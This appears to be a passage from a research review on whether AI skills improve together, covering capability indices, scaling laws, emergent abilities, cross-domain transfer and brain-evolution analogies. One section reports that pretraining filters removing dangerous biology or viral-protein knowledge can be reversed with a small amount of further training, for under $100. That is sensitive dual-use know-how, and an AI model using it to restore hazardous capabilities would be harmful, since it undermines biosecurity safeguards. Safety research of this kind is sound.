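In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the ECI from one dimension to four. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights that express how much it depends on each ability. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The researchers named each dimension after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

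| Dimension | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Long tasks with software tools | Coding and remote freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Reading and general knowledge | Unknown, because nobody had tested the leading models |

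Models outscore experts on science tests partly because the tests favor recall of facts from many fields, and an expert knows only one field well. A model that outscores chemists on multiple-choice questions may still be worse than they are at research.

The four dimensions predicted left-out scores much better than a single one did. However, the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so the method had to estimate each test-taker's four abilities from about six scores on average. With so little data, very different sets of abilities can fit the scores equally well, and repeated runs at first produced different dimensions.

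To get a consistent answer, the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family, such as the Claude Opus series, is probably better than the one before it. The second assumption is reasonable, but it raises the estimates of all four abilities together whenever the data are thin, so the results are poor evidence about whether those abilities really improve together. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs put the groups of people at different levels, mainly for long tasks, though they agreed about the four dimensions and the leading models.

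The choice of four dimensions isn't firmly established either. With three dimensions and the same assumptions, the runs again gave different results. The analysis gives good reason to think one dimension is too few, particularly when the comparison includes people, but the number and names of the others could change as more scores become available.

### Has the general dimension become weaker?

Krakauer thinks AI skills rose together most closely in 2023 and early 2024, when developers were mainly building larger models by similar methods. He thinks these skills have since diverged as developers specialised. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first principal component separately for each, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

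| Period | Models | First component explains |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The samples are too small to show much. With four models and four unrelated tests, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variance by chance, so the final figure is almost uninformative. Krakauer calls the result for that period only suggestive.

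He puts more weight on the fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which he found after adding a science benchmark, with seven models in each period. Those periods were short, so a date trend can't explain much of the difference. But in a sample of seven, one unusual model can change the result a lot. His statistical test for a turning point in early 2024 was significant, but it compared sets of models that overlapped almost completely, and he warns that a gradual trend can produce the same result without a real change in structure.

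The tests could also have caused the fall in correlations. As models approach the top score on a benchmark, chance factors such as a badly worded question account for more of the remaining differences between their scores. The benchmark's correlations with other tests then fall, even if the models' skills are as closely related as before. Older tests, such as those of school mathematics, are especially prone to this problem.

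Zhu's scores, from July 2026, are a useful check because they cover more models and newer, mostly harder benchmarks. The first principal component explained 79% of the total variance before any adjustment for date. The tests and the range of models are different, so this figure can't show whether the general dimension has weakened slightly, but it does make a collapse unlikely.

### Do subjects differ in level or in growth?

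Even if no model were unusually good at one subject compared with other models, AI models as a whole could still be further ahead in some subjects than in others, or improve faster in them. The subject versions of the ECI can't show this, because Epoch AI rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If models improved twice as fast at mathematics as at software, the two scores would still rise by similar amounts.

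Time horizons do provide a common scale, because they are measured in human working time. METR's main figures cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, summarises follow-up work from 2025 that compared other domains and found similar exponential growth in each, but at very different levels. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

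A difference in level between subjects can amount to a long delay. Suppose models have a time horizon of 16 hours in one subject and 15 minutes in another, and both horizons double every four months. The first horizon is 64 times as long as the second, which is six doublings, so models would take two years to reach 16 hours in the second subject.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example from computer use. OSWorld is a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People complete about 73% of them. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%, although they could already do some programming tasks that take people far longer. Those scores are now out of date, but they show that a time horizon from one subject could be a misleading guide to another. A time horizon from programming would have overestimated the models' ability to use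 a computer. It would have underestimated their ability to find information in long texts, since they could quickly search documents that would take most people days to read.

Both kinds of difference are compatible with lockstep scaling. If two time horizons double at the same rate, one is a fixed multiple of the other, just as two grades of mammals fall on parallel lines. If one doubles every four months and the other every six, the slower one is proportional to the faster one raised to the power 4/6, or about 0.67, which is still an allometry. In either case, someone who knew the rule could calculate one horizon from the other.

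METR's trends, however, mainly describe how the leading models improve over time, which is the shared improvement that Zhu and Krakauer subtract. Two subjects could have equally steady trends even if the best model in one were mediocre in the other. To predict a model's skill in another subject from its software horizon, a developer would also need to know how far individual models deviate from the trend.

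## Do AI skills appear at the same point as models are scaled up?

A steady overall trend can hide individual skills that appear late or all at once. In AI, the steadiest trend is the fall in language models' average error at predicting text. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether individual skills improve as smoothly as that average.

### Scaling laws

During pre-training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident correct prediction has an error near zero. The loss is the average error. Perplexity, which Pachocki proposed for comparing models, is e raised to the power of the loss.

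In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls by a regular proportion each time developers multiply the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power. Rules of this kind are called scaling laws. For parameters, the law is roughly

loss = (c / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. An allometry has the same form, but here the line slopes downwards on logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues measured an α of 0.076, so a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16% lower.

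A developer can therefore fit the line to small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. But the loss covers everything in the text at once, and most people want to know whether the model can do a particular task.

### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and lists dozens of examples. Typically, several models of increasing size did no better than guessing, and then a larger one did much better.

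| Ability | Model | Arithmetic operations in training when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher (DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 |

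The last of these abilities required about 100 times as much computation as the first. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might explain why it failed the word-meaning test, but PaLM passed with a broadly similar design and more computation.

The scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks on which larger models, including GPT-3, scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

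### What all-or-nothing scoring explains

Some jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model succeeds only if it gets every step right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model with 80% accuracy per step completes the task about 1% of the time (0.80^20), while one with 95% accuracy completes it about 36% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Tasks completed |
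|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 85% | 17 | 4% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

As models are scaled up, the number of steps they get right in a multi-step task rises steadily, while the rate at which they complete the whole task stays low and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this jump. A model with 70% accuracy per step completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 tasks and seem to have no ability.

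Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to explain many of the published jumps. They asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The percentage of correct answers jumped with size, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

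They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which many of the claimed examples came. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Finally, they deliberately made image-recognition networks that improved smoothly with size seem to gain an ability suddenly, by counting a success only when a network got several images in a row right.

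Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit in the scoring didn't fully explain this pattern, and they couldn't use it to predict when scores would rise.

### What it leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some jumps are illusions. Even where they are right, tasks become feasible at different points. With 90% accuracy per step, a model completes a 5-step task 59% of the time, a 20-step task 12% of the time and a 60-step task 0.2% of the time. As per-step accuracy rises, these tasks become feasible one after another, even though that single number predicts success on all of them. A skill's late arrival is therefore not, on its own, evidence that it scales independently.

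The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters, because a program with one fatal error doesn't run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. In that case, they couldn't have used it to predict the jump.

Some jumps remain even under gradual scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two exam benchmarks by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

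Luck in training explains other sudden jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in random details, such as their starting values. At many sizes, the models split into those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly couldn't, and the split remained when error was measured on a continuous scale. The share of successful models rose fairly smoothly with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump, because the typical result switched from failure to success.

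*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Pythia, a public set of language models, using ten training runs at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared when a model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. Copying that attention pattern into a version of the same model from slightly earlier in training gave it most of the ability.

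### How many sudden gains make a smooth curve

If models gain some skills abruptly, it may seem odd that the loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation with three assumptions:

- A model learns many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and at any moment it either has or lacks each one.
- Some quanta help to predict text more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
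- The usefulness of the quanta follows a power law, so the kth most useful one helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

An α of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple and makes skill 10 useful a hundredth as often as skill 1. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, a model needs 100 times as much text to learn skill 10 as skill 1. In the table below, one unit of text is enough to learn skill 1, and every skill removes the same amount of error each time it is useful.

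| Units of training text | Skills learned | Avoidable error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% |

After the first few skills, every hundredfold increase in text cuts the remaining error to about a tenth, which gives a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. Skill 50 takes 2,500 units of text. Until then, a test of skill 50 alone would show no progress, although the model would already have lost almost 99% of its avoidable error. Learning the skill would then remove only another 0.02% of the original error. A rare skill can therefore arrive late and suddenly without a visible change in the loss. (In real language models α is nearer 0.08, so the error falls much more slowly.)

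The same model explains why AIs improve gradually at some tasks. When a task uses many skills from across the order, an AI gets a little better at it with each one it learns. Improvement is sudden when a task depends on a single skill, or on several with similar frequencies.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 small tasks. In each task, a network had to predict whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even, and some tasks were much more common than others. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

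The evidence from real language is weaker. In Pythia models, the error on most tokens fell at several model sizes, so either several quanta helped with each token or the learning was gradual. The researchers also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to draw on the same skill. The sizes of these groups fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, against a predicted 1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. They consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns is discrete. Their theory also treats skills as independent, although some skills probably require others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

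If the quanta model is roughly right, skills arrive at different points but in the same order for every model trained on the same mix of text. We could then infer from a model's loss which skills it has, which is a form of lockstep scaling. A different mix would change how often each skill is useful, and therefore the order in which skills arrive.

Zhao and colleagues found that a modest change in the mix of training data can determine whether a model has a skill. They reset parts of a small language model in 80 different random ways and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest did at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, every copy did about as well as guessing or better. The skill in this experiment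 was mostly the ability to answer in the required format.

### Can developers predict when a skill will appear?

Researchers have predicted some skills well, as Ruan and colleagues did for GPT-4's performance as an agent, but a method that works on one task may not work on others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped.

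Some of these failures may be due to the experiment rather than the skill. One reading test showed no trend across models with similar losses, but a clearer trend across models with a wider range of losses. The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues found that measuring it on computer code instead of ordinary web text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. This is a problem for any proposal to compare developers' models by perplexity.

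Newer methods do better on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its errors on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. That average could still hide a large error on a skill that improved suddenly.

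Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a single skill, recognising a repeated sequence and continuing it correctly, would appear during a training run. Before a small language model learns this skill, it develops an internal component that attends to the previous token. In 30 training runs, the skill appeared a median of 975 training steps after the component did. Howe then fixed a rule that predicted a 300-step window in which the skill would appear in each new run. The skill appeared inside the window in 19 of 20 new runs, which used a different model width or a different artificial language. The loss was as good as the component at ranking the original 30 runs by when the skill appeared, but it gave only about 50 steps' warning.

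When Howe built a language in which the component was useful for another purpose, the rule gave false alarms in all ten runs that could never learn the skill. Adding a second signal removed the false alarms. The models were tiny, though, and Howe already knew which component to look for. A developer watching for virology skill would first have to find out what comes before it.

### Prediction after reinforcement learning

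A useful forecast also has to account for the training that follows pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimated, for each amount of pre-training computation, the score that only 2% of further-trained models should exceed. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from one period remained accurate in the next, when the share of models scoring below them differed from the expected 98% by less than two percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the estimate.

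For models with 13 billion parameters, the near-best mathematics score rose from 3% for the oldest models in the data to 94% for the newest. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%. Pre-trained models were already close to the near-best score on the broad test but far below it in mathematics, which suggests that much of the gain in mathematics came from training after pre-training.

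Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) used chess to study the link between pre-training and post-training. They pre-trained models on human games, showed them worked examples of reasoning, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions to puzzles. Pre-training loss predicted puzzle scores well for a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pre-training also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

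Individual moves were less predictable than the average score. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, though it also strengthened some wrong ones. A test before reinforcement learning could easily have missed those correct moves. Shen and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same kind of puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about skills that the training didn't target.

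*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) accurately predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times more computation, but it studied programs that play two video games, not language models. The scoring method also mattered, since a rating of relative playing strength was much more predictable than the average game score.

### Rare and specialised skills

Lacking one specialised skill can make a model fail most attempts at a task. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on 19 steps of a 20-step task but only 10% on the remaining step, which requires unusual knowledge. It will complete the task about 4% of the time. If it becomes as good at that step as at the others, it will complete the task 36% of the time, while its average accuracy per step rises only from 91% to 95%. Testing each step separately would show that the model was weak at only one, provided the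 testers knew what the steps were.

Under the quanta model, a rare skill could also appear early if a developer made the relevant text more common in the training data. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill that helps with one passage in 100 million. It would need 100 billion passages of ordinary text to see that many. If the developer made such passages 1,000 times more common, 100 million would be enough. They would still be only one passage in 100,000, so they might barely affect the model's general scores.

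Mathematics is a public example of how much one skill can improve when developers work on it. A company that trained a model for drug discovery might similarly improve the model's virology skill without meaning to.

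## Do AI models have one underlying ability, or many skills trained at once?

AI skills may have risen together so far because a single ability lies behind them all, or because developers have improved many unrelated abilities separately. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. If a company trains a model for drug discovery, the effect on the model's other skills depends on which explanation is right.

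AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent world. Later, language models trained only to predict web text beat specialised programs at many language tasks, as we would expect in the deep world.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether a model has one underlying ability or many skills trained at once, so distinguishing the two requires changing the training for one skill while keeping the rest of the training the same.

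| Experiment | One underlying ability | Many separate abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on one subject | Every skill improves | Only that subject improves |
| Leave one subject out of training | Every skill suffers slightly, or none does | Only that subject suffers |

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because Claude models have their own pattern of strengths. It gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data, though that spending would also make sense if training in one field helped in others. In a purely contingent world, developers would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, so progress would stay broad only as long as they could fund it.

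### Leaving one subject out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about dangerous biology and some without. Their strict filter removed any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a second AI model in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that the term list would have removed.

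The researchers tested the models on questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of facts related to biological weapons. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In the harder "cloze" version, the prompt doesn't list the answers together, and the researchers check which one the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

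| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

On the cloze questions, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This may be because the answer options contain clues, even though O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

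The general scores barely changed. With the gentler filter, the MMLU score was 0.1 points lower than with no filter, so nobody could have told from that score alone which model had learned about dangerous viruses. This is close to what we would expect in the contingent world, at least for factual knowledge.

Larger models might be able to make up for text missing from their training data by reasoning from related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their best method removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but filtering did not noticeably lower its scores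 on biology, other sciences or non-science subjects.

That model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, leaving the model about as good as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the computing power. With either method, filtered models got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap widened. The larger filtered models did not catch up by reasoning from biology or chemistry. We can't tell from models this small whether much larger ones would.

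*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest estimate of how much one skill can improve without its own training data. The models in the study learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of text. The researchers trained some of them without any viral proteins, then had them predict how mutations would affect various proteins and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements.

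| Proteins | Rise in correlation from smallest to largest model, no filter | Same, viral proteins removed | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

About a third of the improvement on viral proteins came from larger models learning more about other proteins, and the rest depended on viral data. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%, and some close relatives of viral proteins remained in the training data. The loss varied widely between viral families. For the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, which include HIV, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza.

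Filtering doesn't remove everything a developer might want to remove. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If so, a skill that draws on all kinds of text would be much harder to leave out than knowledge of particular viruses.

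### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model may lack facts but still be able to use them when given them. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract.

The filtered models had therefore kept a general ability to read and apply technical text, even on a subject missing from their training. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so success on them doesn't show that a filtered model given many papers could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed.

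Further training can also restore the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, and the filter's effect lasted more than ten times as long as that of safeguards added after pre-training. But 305 million tokens is only about one for every 1,800 in the original training, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. They restored the skills of their own largest protein model for at most about $80.

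A model that had to learn biology from nothing would probably need far more text than that. The quick recovery suggests that the filtered models already had most of what the skill requires, such as reading, general biology and an understanding of how experiments work. However, the new training text included papers used to write the benchmark's questions, so some of the recovery may have been memorisation.

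### Training on one subject

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If all skills depended on one ability, a model that practised only mathematics should get better at everything.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating a stronger model's solutions to the same kind of problems.

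| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

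Reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly helped with science and programming, but it raised the medical score by only 2.6 points. Imitation improved mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it made the model far worse at following instructions. How far a skill transfers therefore depends on the training method as well as on which skills are related. The jump in the planning score may be misleading, since a model can score as low as 10.7% by answering in the wrong format.

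Transfer also depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained a separate copy of each of two Qwen2.5 models on each of six subjects, using 3,000 problems per subject. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the model was trained on a different subject. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program would do improved mainly when the model was trained on those tasks.

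Cheng and colleagues also compared models that different teams had built from the same starting point. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 but only 0.5% on zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Cheng and colleagues' own model, trained on all six subjects, scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 and 45.2% on the puzzles. But the puzzle test gives partial credit, so a score as low as 0.5% may mean that Open-Reasoner-Zero often failed to give a readable answer.

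Some of this transfer may come from skills the models already had. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training had taught the models a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so practice in almost any subject could bring it out. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this with the finding that training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, raised mathematics scores nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Most of that gain can't have come from learning new mathematics, so the training seems to have drawn out what the model already knew.

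In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on games raised its algebra score by 21.8%, although it did poorly at the games. Its rewards jumped early in training because it learned the answer format, which could also have helped with algebra.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the models had practised and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Results in those other subjects varied widely, with one model gaining 24 points and another losing 28.

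Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics got better at mathematics and programming but worse at questions about law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on a mixture of other subjects got better at mathematics but worse at questions like those it was trained on. Hu and colleagues think mathematics and programming share a step-by-step method, whereas legal and medical questions have little in common with each other.

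Even the same two subjects can affect each other differently in different experiments, which would not happen if a model had a single ability that only went up or down. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse, the opposite of what Huan and colleagues found. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a model on mathematics after science lowered its science score by 12.9 points compared with training on science alone, while training on mathematics first raised it by 2.5 points.

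The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues restricted mathematics training to mostly hard problems, the AIME 2024 score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on a set of fairly easy programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on all six subjects at once avoided most such losses and usually matched or beat training on the tested subject alone, though it used six times as many problems. This suggests that a developer can improve many separate skills together with little interference, so scores could rise together even without one underlying ability.

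Targeted training can improve one skill much more than others. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training a model to use software tools through about 2,000 tasks, such as creating a playlist in a music database. Its scores rose by 7.8 and 9.8 points on two tests of tool use, but stayed level or rose modestly in mathematics, science and programming.

Skills within a single subject can be uneven as well. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written by experts in language, literature and logic. The better models were good at logical relations between statements but struggled with ambiguity and literary style. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds such skills "piecemeal", but their data don't establish this, because the models differed in much more than post-training. The two models that had only been pre-trained scored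 almost nothing, perhaps because they were bad at answering questions in general.

In these experiments, models seem to use a general ability to read, reason and follow instructions across many subjects, but they also need knowledge and methods from training data on each subject. Better general reasoning would probably help a model use the virology it already knows, but it would help much less with facts the model had never seen, unless the user supplied them.

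### Systems built for one subject

A system can be strong in one field without having much general ability. Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model has 3 billion parameters, less than half as many as the language models in *Deep Ignorance*. It can predict the effects of mutations but can't answer history questions, because it was trained only on protein sequences.

Systems trained on a single skill show that a strong skill doesn't always require strong general ability. Because they were trained on nothing else, they aren't evidence of how separate a general model's skills are. Epoch AI notes that most leading developers now try to build models that do everything, so the best-known benchmarks mostly compare general models.

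### Explanations borrowed from biology

Biologists' explanations of brain size have fairly close counterparts in AI.

| In brains | In AI models |
|---|---|
| A shared growth schedule enlarges every region | Broad pre-training improves every skill |
| Connected regions have to stay in proportion to work | Different tasks depend on some of the same sub-skills |
| Selection favours many regions at the same time | Developers work on many skills because customers want them |
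| Selection enlarges one region | Developers train one skill |

More computing power in pre-training improves many skills by different amounts, much as a longer growth schedule enlarges brain regions by different amounts. The comparison has limits, because the filtering experiments show that more pre-training improves performance much less on a subject that is missing from the data. A shared mechanism isn't a complete explanation in either field. *Allocating structure to function*, which supports the "late equals large" hypothesis, accepts that biologists still have to explain why natural selection kept that growth pattern. In AI, developers keep using broad pre-training because it has worked well and produces models that sell.

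The second explanation, that different tasks use some of the same skills, doesn't require a general ability. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) breaks reasoning into five sub-skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for errors. To find the top speed of a weight on a spring, for example, a model has to recall a law of physics, work through the motion, calculate the speed and check the units. Many mathematics problems use the same steps. As in Thomson's account of intelligence tests, this overlap would make scores correlate even if the five sub-skills were unrelated.

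Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning kept the five sub-skills fairly balanced, while imitation strengthened one or two and often pushed others below their starting level. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studied models that work on a computer's command line. The models mostly used the same skills together before and after reinforcement learning. Training seemed mainly to change which skills they chose for a task and how they combined them.

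The third explanation is closest to Epoch AI's contingent world. Willemet suggests that brain regions may follow regular scaling rules mostly because the selection pressures on them are correlated. In both brains and models, correlated demands could improve abilities together without a shared mechanism. A species that needs better vision may also need better memory and movement, just as a customer who wants a model to write software may also want it to read documents and do arithmetic.

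Training a model only to use tools resembles breeding guppies for a larger telencephalon, since in both cases one skill or brain region grew much more than the others. The four explanations can all be true at once. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* makes the same point about theories of brain evolution, and AI developers usually do broad pre-training first and targeted training later. In Avin and colleagues' simulation, brains whose regions evolved together did best when it was useful to get roughly the right proportions quickly, while brains whose regions evolved separately did best when accuracy mattered more than speed. An AI developer can get both advantages by using one kind of training after the other.

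### Where the comparison with brains fails

*Inferring Evolutionary Process From Neuroanatomical Data* notes that biologists generally interpret an unusually large brain region as an adaptation for the region's function. But a larger region doesn't necessarily mean greater ability, and the guppies with a larger telencephalon did better on only some tasks. AI researchers have the opposite problem, because they can measure a model's performance but usually don't know which parts of the model produced it.

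Benchmarks also differ from brain regions in that they aren't parts of a whole. Anatomists broadly agree on the main regions of the brain, and the volumes of those regions add up to the brain's total volume. Benchmarks have no such total, and anyone can write a new one. If researchers added five more mathematics tests to a collection, mathematics would count for more in the first principal component even though no model had changed.

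Developers can train a model to keep its knowledge of one subject more separate from the rest. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers this knowledge into a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. One training run produces a model with the knowledge and a model without it. The experiments removed knowledge of Spanish, or of the biology in Wikipedia. Because the training method created this separation, it isn't evidence that ordinary models store subjects separately.

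The biggest difference between brain evolution and AI development is that developers choose what to train. Natural selection can act only on variation that already exists, whereas a developer can buy data for the subjects where its model is behind and release a better model months later. Some of the correlation between AI skills may therefore reflect what the industry has decided to measure. We can't infer how strongly AI skills are linked from how strongly brain regions are linked, but the biologists' experimental designs are still useful.

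Related AI models, like related species, are not independent pieces of evidence. Of the 18 models that Hu and colleagues compared, five started from the same base model, and another four from a second model or a modified copy of it. If a base model had scored low on a test by chance, every model built on it would seem to have improved more than it really had.

Hu and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing each model with its own starting point, which is similar to biologists' method of independent contrasts. But biologists' standard corrections assume that lineages stay separate once they split, and AI developers keep borrowing from one another. Those five models, for example, started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had trained on the outputs of its own model R1, so their starting point had two parents.

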